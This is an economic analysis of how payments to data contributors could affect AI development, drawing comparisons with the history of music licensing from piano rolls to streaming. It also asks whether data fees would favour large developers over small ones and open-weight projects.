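A charge per unit of data discourages developers from training on more of it. Suppose a group of owners holds five trillion tokens of legal text. The first trillion would add $50 million to a model's value, and each further trillion would add $10 million less than the one before. At $25 million per trillion, the developer buys three trillion and pays $75 million. It forgoes the other two trillion, which would have added $30 million in value and cost nothing to supply. A lump sum of $75 million for all five trillion would pay the owners the same amount and produce a better model. A revenue share also leaves the developer free to use all the text.

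New work is different because someone still has to produce it. Contributors have a reason to write more if they are paid per unit, but not if they receive a fixed lump sum regardless of output. A revenue share gives each contributor little incentive, since one person among thousands receives only a tiny part of the revenue from any improvement. Dai and colleagues combine a unit price with a fixed sum for this reason.

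The form of payment also affects how much AI people use. Suppose a single developer faces the demand curve Q = 100 − P and spends 20 to serve each unit. The table shows three ways to pay contributors the same total of 400.

| Payment to contributors | Price | Use | Developer's profit before training costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Lump sum of 400 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 17% of revenue | 62 | 38 | 1,196 |
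| Charge of 11.7 per unit of use | 66 | 34 | 1,166 |

A lump sum doesn't change the developer's most profitable price, because the developer owes the same amount however much it sells. A charge per use makes each sale less profitable, so the price rises and use falls by about 15%. This charge would affect cheap, high-volume services most. A revenue share has an effect between those of a lump sum and a charge per use.

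Investment depends mostly on how much the developer keeps from making a better model. If the developer pays a lump sum agreed in advance, it keeps all the extra revenue, so as long as it can afford the fee, it has the same reason to invest as before. But it also bears the whole risk of failure, and a fee larger than the expected profit would stop the project. If contributors raise the fee at each renewal because the developer has done well, the lump sum starts to work like a revenue share.

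A revenue share gives a developer less reason to invest, as Shapiro warns about patent royalties. Suppose that revenue rises with the square root of the training budget, so that quadrupling the budget doubles revenue. If contributors take a share s of revenue, the developer's most profitable budget is multiplied by (1 − s)². A 3% share would cut the budget by about 6%, a delay of about 18 days if budgets grow 3.5-fold a year. If serving customers uses half of revenue, a 3% share takes 6% of the remainder, and the delay doubles to about five weeks.

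The earlier estimate for a 3% levy was 17 days, but the two figures shouldn't be added together. The earlier one assumes that the levy uses up money the developer would have spent on computing, while this one assumes that the developer can borrow freely and invests less because it expects a smaller return.

Revenue shares can also add up. If nine collecting societies each won 3%, developers would owe 27% of revenue, which by the same calculation would cut the training budget by 47% and delay development by about six months. One society acting for all nine groups would have a reason to ask for less, because it would consider the income that all nine would lose if developers built weaker models. Contributors are therefore most likely to slow frontier AI if many separate groups each win a percentage of revenue for something that developers can't replace.

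## What collective licensing did to music technology

In music, several groups have each claimed a share of a technology's income. For more than a century, songwriters, publishers, musicians and record labels have demanded payment from piano-roll makers, radio stations, record companies, internet radio and streaming services. These cases are only analogies for AI, but they show how a technology fared when companies actually had to pay, which the economic models of bargaining can't show.

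A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. The musical work is the tune and the words, which a publisher usually controls. The sound recording is one particular performance, which usually belongs to a record label. Different bodies license the two, often at very different prices.

### Piano rolls

A player piano plays a song from holes punched in a paper roll. Around 1900, publishers sold sheet music for about ten cents a copy, but the law didn't entitle them to payment for piano rolls. A federal court in Massachusetts had ruled in 1888 that a roll didn't infringe the copyright in the song, and an appeals court in Washington ruled the same way on wax cylinders in 1901.

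Some roll makers paid songwriters anyway. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) traces the practice to 1882 and a predecessor of the Aeolian Company. In 1902 Aeolian signed contracts with many major publishers for the right to make rolls, in case a court decided that such a right existed. It then paid for the test case, a publisher's lawsuit against the rival Apollo Company, and by about 1906 had spent $50,000 on it, or more than $1.2 million in 2018 dollars. Rivals told Congress that Aeolian wanted a monopoly. The lawyer Nathan Burkan defended Aeolian, replying that the contracts covered neither all popular music nor sound recordings.

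In White-Smith v. Apollo (1908), the Supreme Court ruled for Apollo because nobody could "see and read" the music on a piano roll. Congress changed the law a year later. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2015 report *Copyright and the Music Marketplace*, the new law gave song owners a right over rolls and records but, out of concern about Aeolian, attached the first compulsory licence in American copyright law. An owner could still refuse to let anyone record a song, but once they had authorised one recording, anybody else could make their own for two cents a copy.

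The player piano prospered under this licence. It made up about a tenth of American piano sales in 1909 and half in 1919, according to trade figures discussed on Mechanical Music Digest, an enthusiasts' site. Sales then fell from 194,855 in 1923 to 37,004 in 1929 and 2,744 in 1931, according to census figures quoted in *Demise of the Player Piano* (Dyer, 2001). The piano trade blamed cars, films, radio and the phonograph. The two-cent fee is an unlikely cause, because record makers owed the same fee and records helped to replace the player piano.

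Songwriters did less well. The rate stayed at two cents until 1978, while consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold. Few companies used the compulsory licence itself, but Peters (2004), then head of the Copyright Office, told Congress in *Statement of Marybeth Peters* that it acted as a ceiling on private deals. Record companies had no reason to pay more than the legal rate. When an earlier head of the office proposed abolishing the licence in 1961, publishers and composers objected because they were used to the system and feared disruption. They settled for an increase to 2.75 cents.

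The law on AI training is now about where the law on piano rolls was before 1909, with courts divided and large companies already holding some contracts. A statutory licence would stop one developer from gaining exclusive use of an archive, as Congress feared Aeolian would do with popular songs. The history of the two-cent rate also suggests that officials may err by letting a payment lose value over time. Setting the payment as a percentage of revenue would largely avoid this.

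### ASCAP and the radio boycott

Songwriters and publishers founded the collecting society ASCAP in 1914 to charge for public performances, which no composer could monitor alone. Radio became its most important customer when the Depression cut record sales. ASCAP won 3% of stations' advertising income in the early 1930s and 5% from 1935, then asked for 7.5% in 1940, according to WorldHistory.us. Stations couldn't bypass ASCAP because its members had given it the exclusive right to license their songs. It also sold only a blanket licence, so a station that wanted one song had to pay for all of them.

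The broadcasters set up their own society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), which opened in April 1940. On 1 January 1941 the networks stopped playing ASCAP's music. In *To American Music-Lovers* (1941), a public letter, the National Association of Broadcasters told listeners that stations were "not now permitted" to play the songs. This was true, but the stations had also rejected ASCAP's price.

For ten months network stations played tunes whose copyright had expired, and bands that wanted airtime had to do the same. Glenn Miller's orchestra had hits that year with "American Patrol" and "Song of the Volga Boatmen", both in the public domain (*1941 ASCAP Boycott*, 2015). BMI signed new composers and others whose ASCAP contracts were about to expire. Blues, country and folk musicians reached a national audience that the networks had rarely given them, and they kept it after the boycott ended.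 Priceonomics notes that migration and other economic forces also spread these styles, so the boycott probably sped up a change already under way.

ASCAP settled in the autumn for 2.75% of sales on network programmes and 2.25% on local ones, according to Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music*. That was about half the old rate. ASCAP controlled most of the country's popular songs but still lost, because the broadcasters had other music to play and acted together, so a listener who missed Cole Porter couldn't hear him on a rival network.

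This episode is the best historical support for the idea that a strike by data contributors would redirect AI without slowing it. Radio kept broadcasting but changed its material, much as an AI developer might turn to open text and commissioned work. AI developers would be in a weaker position than the networks if one of them signed while the others held out, since its model would have material the others lacked. An agreement among developers to hold out could also violate antitrust law.

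The government was meanwhile pursuing both societies. ASCAP and BMI each accepted a consent decree in 1941, which is a settlement that a court enforces, and the Justice Department has since amended the terms. The U.S. Copyright Office lists the main ones as they stood in 2015:

- The societies may take only non-exclusive rights, so a station can also buy directly from a composer or publisher.
- They must license anyone who applies, without discriminating between similar users.
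- They must accept any songwriter or publisher who meets a low minimum standard.
- They must offer alternatives to the blanket licence, such as a fee for each programme that uses their music.
- If talks fail, a federal judge in New York sets a reasonable fee.

An applicant may start using the music before anyone has agreed on a price, and pays the final rate retroactively. The decrees therefore let composers bargain as a group but not refuse permission. This removes almost all the delay that opponents of licensing fear. A similar rule for AI would let a developer train before the fee was settled. Contributors would give up more than composers did, because a radio station that stops paying can stop playing a song, while a developer can't easily remove a book from a trained model.

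The decrees also kept the price down. In 2011 and 2013, large publishers tried to withdraw their digital rights from the two societies to negotiate separately with Pandora, an internet radio company. Pandora agreed to pay them more than the societies' rate. Judges then ruled that a publisher's catalogue had to be entirely in a society or entirely out. When ASCAP cited the new deals in asking for a rate rising to 3% of revenue, the judge set 1.85%, partly because two publishers had refused to give Pandora the song lists it would have needed to remove their music.

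According to *Internet Radio* (Stockment 2010), by the 2000s an ordinary radio station paid about 2% of its revenue each to ASCAP and BMI, and less to a smaller society. ASCAP and BMI together therefore took about 4%, compared with the 5% that ASCAP alone had charged before the boycott. Competition and court supervision kept the separate charges from piling up in the way Cournot's model would predict. The Justice Department reviewed the decrees again in 2014 and 2019 and left them in place both times.

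### The musicians' strike against recording

In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians tried to curb recorded music, which was replacing its members. Radio stations and jukeboxes played records in place of live bands. Stations paid composers for each broadcast but paid nothing to the musicians on the record. Under its president, James Petrillo, the union banned its members from making commercial records from 1 August. They could still play at concerts and on live radio, and could record discs for the armed forces.

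Senators had trouble finding out what the union wanted. The National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports* (1943) reprinted testimony in which Petrillo described a strike "against the machine" and spoke of a musician who "makes a machine that destroys himself". The strike put pressure on record companies, but radio stations and bars, which weren't part of the talks, got much of the benefit of replacing musicians.

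In February 1943 the union offered to return to work if record companies paid it a fixed royalty on each record, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone controlled, according to *The Silence Was Deafening*, a history by the union's branch Local 802 AFM. They asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back. Decca gave in that year. RCA and Columbia held out until 11 November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. The union ignored a request from President Roosevelt to end the ban sooner.

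The royalty ran from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, or 1% of the price. Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that no American company had previously paid a union a fee on each item it made.

The ban did reduce recording. Companies released recordings they had stockpiled before the deadline and reissued old ones. When the film *Casablanca* made "As Time Goes By" popular, no singer could record it with a band, so Victor reissued Rudy Vallee's 1931 version (DownBeat, 2024). Singers began recording with vocal groups instead of instruments. Many jazz historians think the ban helped solo singers overtake the big bands, and it left the early years of bebop poorly documented. Wartime rationing of shellac, which records were made of, also held back production, so the strike's own effect on sales is hard to measure.

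Recorded music kept replacing live music despite the settlement, which did not limit how often stations and jukeboxes could play the records they already had. In 1947 Congress banned employers from paying into funds that unions alone controlled. The musicians struck again for most of 1948, and the royalty survived under an independent trustee, who spent it on free public concerts. Some musicians therefore got paid work from the technology but gained no say over its use.

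According to WorldHistory.us, the musicians did better than ASCAP because nobody else could supply what they withheld. Old recordings were a partial substitute, which helps explain why the companies could hold out for so long. Experts who write and grade answers for AI developers are in a similar position, since a developer's existing data can partly replace their new work. The price that settled the strike would hardly matter to a frontier developer today. A charge of 1% on all of Anthropic's revenue would be about $800 million a year, which would delay the company by about five days under the formula used earlier for data costs.

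### Internet radio

American radio stations still pay nothing for the sound recordings they broadcast. In 1995 Congress gave labels and performers a right to payment for digital transmissions, and in 1998 it added a statutory licence for internet stations that don't let listeners pick the songs. The labels therefore couldn't refuse these stations. Officials would set the price, and a single body, SoundExchange, would collect it.

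The first rates, in 2002, provoked an outcry from small stations. The Librarian of Congress lowered the rates, and Congress passed a law that let small stations pay a share of their revenue or expenses instead through 2005. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings and Ephemeral Recordings* (2007) set the rates for the following years and dropped the revenue option. Each station would owe a fee every time one listener heard one song, starting at 0.08 cents for 2006 and rising to 0.19 cents for 2010. The fees were retroactive, so stations already owed more than a year's worth.

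The judges had to estimate the royalty rate a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. According to Jeweler's 2007 report for Congress, *Statutory Royalty Rates for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings*, they started from deals between labels and on-demand services, where listeners choose each song, and adjusted the price. Small stations had asked for a rate of 5% of revenue. The judges found no clear way to separate small stations from large ones, and wrote that they "cannot guarantee a profitable business to every market entrant".

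Michael Clark ran a web station that played Christmas songs all year from an attic in Virginia, and took in $1,076 in 2006 from advertising and donations. Under the new rates he owed $7,471 for that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Web DJs silenced by royalty fees*, and he shut the station. That bill corresponds to about 9.3 million plays, which would have cost $17,700 at the 2010 rate. Under the old cap of 10–12% of revenue, he would have owed at most about $130 before any minimum fee.

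The newspaper reported that hundreds of other stations also closed before the new rates took effect. Services that hosted hobby stations had smaller losses than this suggests. Live365 lost about 300 of its 10,000 stations, and about 250 new ones still opened each month, down from 350. LoudCity went from 550 stations to about 500 even though it paid their royalties, so some owners were reacting to the fear of a bill rather than an actual one. Stockment quotes a higher estimate from the head of a webcasters' association, who said that fees had driven most of the country's 10,000 or so small commercial stations to close or operate in secret, but the association was campaigning against the fees.

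Pandora, the largest service, was also in danger. It expected to owe $18 million for 2008 on revenue of $25 million, or 72%, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Satellite radio paid 6% of revenue in 2007, rising to 8% by 2012. The rates differed because satellite services came under an older legal standard, which required judges to consider a fair income for the service and to minimise disruption to the industry.

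Pandora's founder told students in Berklee's *Outside of the Box* that the company asked its listeners to write to Congress, and thousands did. Congress passed laws in 2008 and 2009 that let SoundExchange and the stations negotiate rates to replace the official ones. Under the July 2009 deal, a large service like Pandora paid the greater of 25% of its revenue or a reduced fee per play. Small services paid 12–14% of revenue. Stockment notes that these rates were still well above those for satellite and cable radio.

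The settlement kept internet radio alive but didn't make it very profitable or diverse. According to figures in *Internet Radio Disparity* (2013), Pandora reported 40 million users for 2009, a hundred times the monthly audience that its rival AccuRadio claimed at about that time. Royalties continued to take around half of Pandora's revenue, and the company never reported an annual profit before the satellite company Sirius XM bought it in 2019. When the special terms for small stations expired at the end of 2015, Live365 lost its investors and closed for more than a year.

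This is the clearest case of the price of a licence hurting a music technology, because the labels had no right to refuse one. The fee per play didn't depend on what a station earned, and the judges took their benchmark from a market in which a few large labels could refuse to sell. A body that set royalties for AI would also have to choose a benchmark, and Reddit's contract with Google would give a very different price from the authors' settlement with Anthropic. Even the compromise rate of 25% of revenue would be heavy for a frontier developer. It would equal 43% of what Anthropic spends on compute, and if the company paid it all out of that budget, the same formula gives a delay of more than three months.

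### Streaming

Services such as Spotify, where listeners choose the song, have no statutory licence for recordings in the United States. They have to negotiate with the labels, and any label can refuse. Three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, account for about two-thirds of American recording revenue, so a service can hardly do without any of them.

Spotify opened in several European countries in October 2008 but didn't reach the United States until July 2011, largely because talks to get the American labels' permission dragged on. That delay of nearly three years is several times longer than the one most of the data prices considered so far would cause a frontier developer. But Rhapsody had offered on-demand streaming to Americans since 2001, so the talks delayed one company rather than the technology.

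Licensing was also expensive. Spotify says it pays about two-thirds of its music revenue to rightsholders, and it had its first full year of profit in 2024, sixteen years after its launch. Streaming still became the main way people listen to recorded music, partly because the labels had a strong reason to make a deal. They could refuse to license Spotify, but they couldn't stop people from copying music for free. Peukert reviews evidence that French and Swedish laws against file-sharing raised sales only briefly, with the effect usually gone within six months. Unlicensed listening has fallen steadily since 2010, as licensed services have spread.

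Songwriters get a much smaller part of this money than the labels. The statutory rate for songs is about 15% of a service's revenue, and most of the rest of the two-thirds goes to the owners of recordings. Publishers blame the official rates for much of this gap, though part of it reflects what labels spend to make and promote the recordings. Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025) explains that the music industry usually opposes new statutory licences because it expects users to pay less under them. It adds that independent musicians might still gain from a statutory licence for AI if the private deals mostly reward the major labels.

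The statutory licence for songs worked badly for streaming until 2018. It dated from 1909 and required a company to notify the owner of each song separately. A service with tens of millions of songs often couldn't find the owners, so it streamed some songs without a valid licence, and publishers sued. One group of publishers demanded $1.6 billion from Spotify.

The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced these notices with a single blanket licence, available from January 2021. A non-profit body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, keeps a database of who owns which songs and passes on the royalties, and the services pay its running costs. In return, Congress limited the services' liability for past infringement. In 2021 the services handed over about $424 million in royalties that they hadn't been able to match to an owner. Eminem's publisher argued in a 2019 lawsuit against Spotify that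 the limit on liability was an unconstitutional seizure of its property, but a judge ruled for Spotify on other grounds in 2024.

AI legislation could follow the same pattern, with developers paying for future use and getting relief from lawsuits over past use. Paying contributors could be difficult in practice, though. The companies that owed the $424 million knew exactly how often customers had played each song and were legally obliged to pay, but still couldn't find the owners.

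The streaming market is concentrated. MIDiA Research, a consultancy, estimated that Spotify had about 32% of the world's music subscribers in late 2023 and the five largest services about 80%. The other four, Tencent, Apple, Amazon and Google, all have larger businesses that can support a service with thin margins. Smaller companies such as Rdio went bankrupt. Licence costs probably contributed, since labels often want large advances. But apps that come with a phone or a shopping subscription would have an advantage even if licences were free, and nobody has cleanly separated the two causes.

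### Levies on copying

European countries mostly charged for home copying without trying to license it. Germany introduced the first levy on recording equipment in 1965, and a 2001 EU directive requires countries that allow private copying to ensure fair compensation for it. The levies are small relative to the price of the product. In the early 2020s, a new smartphone with plenty of storage carried a levy of about €14 in France, or 2% of the price of a €700 phone. Nobody has shown that levies of this size slowed the spread of tape recorders, blank discs or phones.

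Levies on copying equipment have caused a great deal of litigation. In 2010 the EU's highest court ruled that countries couldn't charge them on equipment that businesses clearly bought for purposes other than private copying. Spain replaced its levy with a payment from the state budget, lost in the same court in 2016, and brought the levy back the next year. Britain legalised private copying without any payment in 2014, and the High Court struck the rule down within a year.

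An American case is less reassuring. In 1990 songwriters and publishers sued Sony over digital audio tape, a new format that could make perfect copies. The dispute ended with a 1992 law that put a 2% charge on digital recorders and required a circuit that blocked copies of copies. The format never caught on in homes. High prices were probably the main reason, but years of legal uncertainty and the restrictions on copying likely contributed.

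### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A music service can count how often each song is played, whereas training blends all the works in a corpus. Developers could still pay a collecting society a percentage of revenue, as radio stations pay ASCAP, but dividing the money is hard even with good records. SoundExchange had precise reports of what stations played and still held about $96 million in unclaimed royalties at the end of 2013, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

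Counting also makes permission easier to give. YouTube's Content ID system compares each uploaded video with a library of recordings and films, and lets the owner block the video or take the advertising money. By 2021, owners took the money in more than 90% of cases, according to Peukert, which suggests that most owners will license when it takes no effort. The system works because a copied song is still recognisable in the video, so a similar one could help with chatbots that repeat lyrics or articles, but not with training.

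Music services need particular hits, because a subscriber who can't find Taylor Swift may leave. That gives Swift's label great power over Spotify. A chatbot's users seldom know or care whether one publisher's books were in the training data, and removing more than a thousand news publishers from that data barely changed the test scores of the small models described earlier. Most data contributors could therefore probably win less than record labels have. The main exceptions are contributors to AI products that resemble music services, such as assistants that fetch today's news and song generators whose users want a famous voice.

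Radio networks could not move abroad because they needed transmitters near their listeners and sold their advertising to American companies, though a few stations broadcast into the United States from just across the Mexican border. ASCAP could therefore bargain under one country's law. AI developers can train their models in other countries, so contributors would need a charge on sales, like the proposed European levy, to be in a similar position.

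Music licences also have to be renewed, and a broadcaster needs one for as long as it plays the songs. When ASCAP's licences ran out at the end of 1940, its songs disappeared from the radio networks overnight. A finished AI model does not stop working when its training licence ends.

These histories also leave out products that nobody launched because the rights looked too expensive. They include hobby stations that closed, but not a music service that an investor turned down in 2007. They are therefore better evidence that services can survive modest charges than that high charges do little harm.

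The businesses also have different costs. Spotify can pay two-thirds of its music revenue to rightsholders because the labels bear most of the cost of producing the music. A frontier developer has to rebuild its own product every few months, and compute alone takes more than half of Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic also paid two-thirds of its revenue for data, those two expenses together would exceed its revenue.

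## Whether paying for data would favour the largest developers

Data fees that would be minor for Anthropic could close a company a hundredth of its size. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* predicts that if British law required licences for all training, the companies with the most capital could pay, while the cost and paperwork could be prohibitive for small ones.

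Open Future makes nearly the opposite complaint, that current private deals between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders leave out smaller developers. On this view, a collective licence sold to everyone on the same terms would open up archives that only a few companies can buy today. The two positions are compatible because they describe different ways of charging.

### Flat fees and shares of revenue

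A flat fee of $50 million a year, about what OpenAI pays News Corp, would cost a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion 0.25% of that revenue, and a developer with $200 million 25%. A 2% share of revenue would cost them $400 million and $4 million. The larger developer would prefer the flat fee and the smaller one the share. The two would cost the same for a company with revenue of $2.5 billion.

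The effect on market entry depends on how much a developer must earn to break even. Call this R. Let K be what it spends each year on research and training, m the part of each dollar of revenue left after serving customers, F a flat data fee and s a share of revenue paid for data. The developer breaks even when mR = K + F + sR, so:

R = (K + F)/(m − s)

Suppose m is 0.4, the large developer spends $8 billion on research and training, and the small one spends $80 million. Without data fees, they break even at revenues of $20 billion and $200 million. The flat fee raises the large developer's break-even revenue by 0.6%, to about $20.1 billion, and the small one's by more than 60%, to $325 million. The 2% share raises both by about 5%.

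A charge set as a share of revenue affects a start-up and an established developer equally only if their margins are similar. A start-up that discounts heavily to win customers might keep 10 cents of each dollar of revenue while its established rival keeps 40. A 2% share would then take a fifth of the start-up's margin but a twentieth of its rival's.

Real licences also carry costs that are no lower for smaller buyers. The table shows what some of these costs would be as a percentage of one year's revenue.

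| Terms | Developer earning $20 billion | Developer earning $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $50 million | 0.25% | 25% |
| 2% of revenue | 2% | 2% |
| 2% of revenue, with a minimum of $10 million | 2% | 5% |
| The same, plus $5 million for lawyers and record-keeping | 2.03% | 7.5% |
| 2% of revenue above the first $100 million | 1.99% | 1% |
| One-off claim of $1.5 billion for past training | 7.5% | 750% |

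The last row uses the size of Anthropic's settlement with authors. Damages for past training depend on how many works a developer copied, not on what it earns, so they act like a very large flat fee. Forgiving past copying and charging only for new copying would favour established developers, which would keep the benefit of past copying for free while newcomers paid for the same archives. A yearly charge on sales avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what a developer copied or when.

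Reddy (2026), in *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)*, objects to India's planned royalty on revenue because a charge on global revenue would look like a penalty to Indian start-ups trying to sell abroad, and might push them to Singapore or the United States. A percentage doesn't penalise growth by itself, but the charges could add up if other countries copied the idea. If five countries each took 2% of a developer's global revenue, they would take 10% in total, but if each took 2% of domestic sales, the total would never exceed 2%.

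Reddy opposes the plan but concedes that it would probably benefit Indian model developers, who would get data through a mandatory licence while larger companies carried more of the cost. The committee that drafted the plan intended this benefit, and Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model* reports that the committee counted wider access for start-ups among the merits of statutory licensing. Reddy worries more that foreign developers would withdraw their models, leaving Indian application developers with fewer to choose from.

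### Who has bought licences so far

The known deals support Open Future's description, at least for text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas charted 78 deals and found a relatively concentrated market. Their detailed list of 24 includes eight text licences that name the buyer. At least one of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic is a buyer in each, and the only smaller buyer named is the search start-up Perplexity. The list relies on announcements, company filings and press reports, which are more likely to cover famous buyers, so it probably misses some small deals.

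Start-ups are more common as buyers in music and video, where sellers tend to charge by the item. Independent labels have licensed songs to European music generators for €0.30 to €2 a track, so 10,000 tracks would cost at most €20,000. The image site Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for roughly $6 million. Small developers can buy data when owners sell it in small amounts or at low prices.

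Interviews with European teams that build open models show how hard it is for them to make data deals one at a time. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) reports that OpenEuroLLM, a publicly funded consortium, has no budget for licences and trains only on existing web crawls and synthetic text. The Polish project PLLUM needed a dedicated team to negotiate with publishers, and Slovenian researchers spent two years reaching an agreement with their national library. Even for free text, one interviewee said, searching pages for written opt-outs would use a significant part of the project's computing budget.

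The best evidence that collective terms can help a small developer comes from GPT-NL, a Dutch language model built by the research organisation TNO. The project has a joint agreement with a group of data providers called the Content Board. Each provider gets a share of revenue that depends on how much data it contributed and how much of that the project used. Drabczyk and Tarkowski report that this attracted providers and brought in more high-quality text. Sharing revenue gave the project something to offer publishers even though it could not outbid OpenAI. But this is a single case involving a national model, and Tarkowski works for Open Future, which favours collective payment.

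### Exclusive deals

An exclusive licence can shut out a small developer regardless of the fee. Suppose a news archive would add $100 million to a leading developer's profit if no rival had it, but only $60 million if a smaller rival also had it, in which case the rival would gain $25 million. The leader would pay up to $40 million extra for exclusivity, more than the rival could offer for access, so the publisher would sell only to the leader. This happens whenever competition would reduce the developers' combined profit from the archive, here from $100 million to $85 million.

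Exclusive deals seem to be rare so far. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is the only content licence that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark as exclusive. They note that exclusive access costs more, but most owners prefer to sell the same archive several times. The leader in the example would also waste its $40 million if the rival could train on something similar, and the experiments on removing publishers from training data suggest that it often could. Exclusive deals over material without good substitutes, such as hospital records or today's news, are more dangerous.

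Buying a supplier can have a similar effect. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which organises the labelling of training data. Other developers then had to consider whether to send confidential projects to a company that a competitor partly owned. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe Mercor, which recruits experts, as a "Switzerland" provider, meaning it is neutral between the laboratories.

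A collective licence prevents exclusive deals only if the collecting society has to offer it to everyone. American law has imposed this requirement on music twice, through the compulsory licence of 1909 and the ASCAP decree. A voluntary data union could still sell exclusively to the highest bidder, and its members might earn more that way.

### How much data costs could add to the cost of computing

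Computing costs had already limited frontier development to a few companies before data payments became an issue. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* calls the capital needed for computing the most immediate source of concentration. This need for capital favours companies that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Better models then bring in customers, whose payments fund the next generation of models.

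If a frontier training run costs $1.5 billion and final runs take 10–23% of research computing, as estimated earlier, a newcomer needs roughly $6.5 billion to $15 billion of computing to produce one competitive model. A $50 million data licence would add less than 1% to that. Twenty licences the size of Reddit's, together costing $1.2 billion a year, would add 8–18%, compared with about 3% for a company that already spends as much as Anthropic. If a newcomer needed all twenty archives, its disadvantage would grow noticeably, but computing would still be by far the larger barrier.

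The UK government also found that datasets currently make up a fairly low share of development costs, though it warned that licensing an entire corpus could change this. The Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) summarises a study that identifies skills, computing capacity, energy and land as the main constraints on AI growth, ahead of copyright. The agency is an Australian collecting society with an interest in that conclusion, but the cost figures support it for frontier models.

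A flat fee would hit smaller developers much harder than the largest ones. A fee of $50 million a year would have been about 0.5% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, but 8% of Z.ai's and 12% of MiniMax's at the rates they were spending that year. OpenEuroLLM couldn't have paid it. Flat fees would therefore mostly reduce the number of national, academic and specialist models, leaving the frontier companies' customers with fewer cheap alternatives.

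Vincent and colleagues advise small AI companies to find high-quality information for a particular business and build a relationship with the intermediary that represents the people who produce it, rather than compete for everything. A company that makes software for tax advisers might need only one professional association's material. This would help it in its own market without bringing it closer to the frontier.

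### Models that anyone can download

Any fee is hard to apply to open-weight models, because their developers may earn nothing from them. A flat fee for each release would end most university projects, while a fee of 2% of revenue would raise nothing from a model that earns no revenue.

Open Future's proposal exempts open-source releases. If a university published a model and a hosting company earned $10 million a year in the EU by running it for customers, a 2% rate would cost the company $200,000 and the university nothing. Paul Keller, who works on the proposal, defends this approach in Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*, arguing that research and open models make society less dependent on a few commercial providers. Charging only when someone sells a service would protect this work without judging which developers deserve protection.

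The German government has proposed a similar trigger. Providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU, wherever training took place and whether or not the output resembles a particular work, according to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026). This would presumably cover companies that host open models but not those that only publish them, though the government hasn't released the text of the proposal.

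One objection to an exemption is that large companies also give models away, often for commercial reasons. A company might release a free model to undercut a rival or draw people to its other products, and it would owe nothing. It might also use its own model inside a search engine funded by advertising, where nobody buys access. Open Future says it has yet to choose a unit of use for "deemed model access", which is probably meant for such cases. Without a good rule, a company with many products could report little AI revenue, while a start-up that sells only a chatbot would pay on all its revenue.

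An exemption for open models would also need a definition of "open". *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno³, criticises the definition in the EU's AI Act because it doesn't require access to the training data. The paper argues that this allows "open washing", in which companies such as Meta call a model open but restrict how people may use it. A loose definition would let large developers claim the exemption, but a strict one would exclude some small developers. The AI Act's own exemption still requires developers of open general-purpose models to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, so they would have some compliance costs even if they paid no levy.

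Contributors complain that they lose control when a developer releases a model's weights. A developer that runs its model as a service can block long quotations from a licensed book, but nobody can enforce that limit once people have downloaded the weights. A data union that cares about how its data is used may therefore refuse to license it to developers of open models, or charge them more. Vincent, who supports both collective bargaining and open projects, calls the tension between them "a really big deal".

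A share of revenue gives contributors little if the model is free. GPT-NL, which pays its contributors from revenue, isn't open. It is free for research, but companies have to buy a licence, which gives publishers revenue to share. Drabczyk and Tarkowski attribute the paid licence to the cost of further development and to the project's view that Dutch competition law wouldn't let a publicly funded model enter the market for free.

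Exempting open models wouldn't spread power very far by itself. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that a downloaded model still needs computing power, further training and oversight, which only a few organisations can currently provide. They want public institutions to supply these. Keller would spend part of the levy on public AI infrastructure, but accepts that the levy alone couldn't pay for it.

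### Why Mistral asks for a levy

Mistral supports a levy, although it is much smaller than its American rivals and would have to pay too. Its external affairs chief told AFP that the company had in mind 1.0–1.5% of revenue. A developer with $200 million of European sales would pay $2 million to $3 million a year, enough to license 400 to 600 books at HarperCollins's rate.

Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, proposed that developers who pay the levy should in return be shielded from liability for training on material openly available online. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* calls Mistral the chief beneficiary of its own plan, because a small, predictable charge would cost far less than open-ended litigation or thousands of separate licences.

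That criticism is fair, but the levy itself wouldn't favour Mistral. If Mistral made 60% of its sales in the EU and an American rival made 20%, a 1.5% levy on EU sales would take 0.9% of Mistral's total revenue and 0.3% of its rival's. Mistral would gain by replacing a legal risk that could ruin a small company with a charge that rises only with its EU sales. The legal protection would also cover OpenAI and Google, which face larger claims. Mensch also wants licensing to continue for uses beyond training, so richer companies could still outbid Mistral for news to use in answers.

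### Concentration among the sellers

Large rightsholders could undermine equal terms by staying out of the collective licence, as the British opt-in scheme allows. A start-up would get the society's licence at the same price as everyone else but lack the catalogues its rivals had bought directly. The UK government also expects a licensing requirement to benefit larger rightsholders more than individuals and small firms, because the requirement alone would not reduce the cost of making small deals.

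Large sellers and large buyers also suit each other. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own services. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that such payments create lock-in, because a publisher that builds its systems on one developer's models finds it expensive to switch. A start-up can't offer credits that a publisher would value as highly. In music streaming, a few large labels likewise deal mainly with a few large services.

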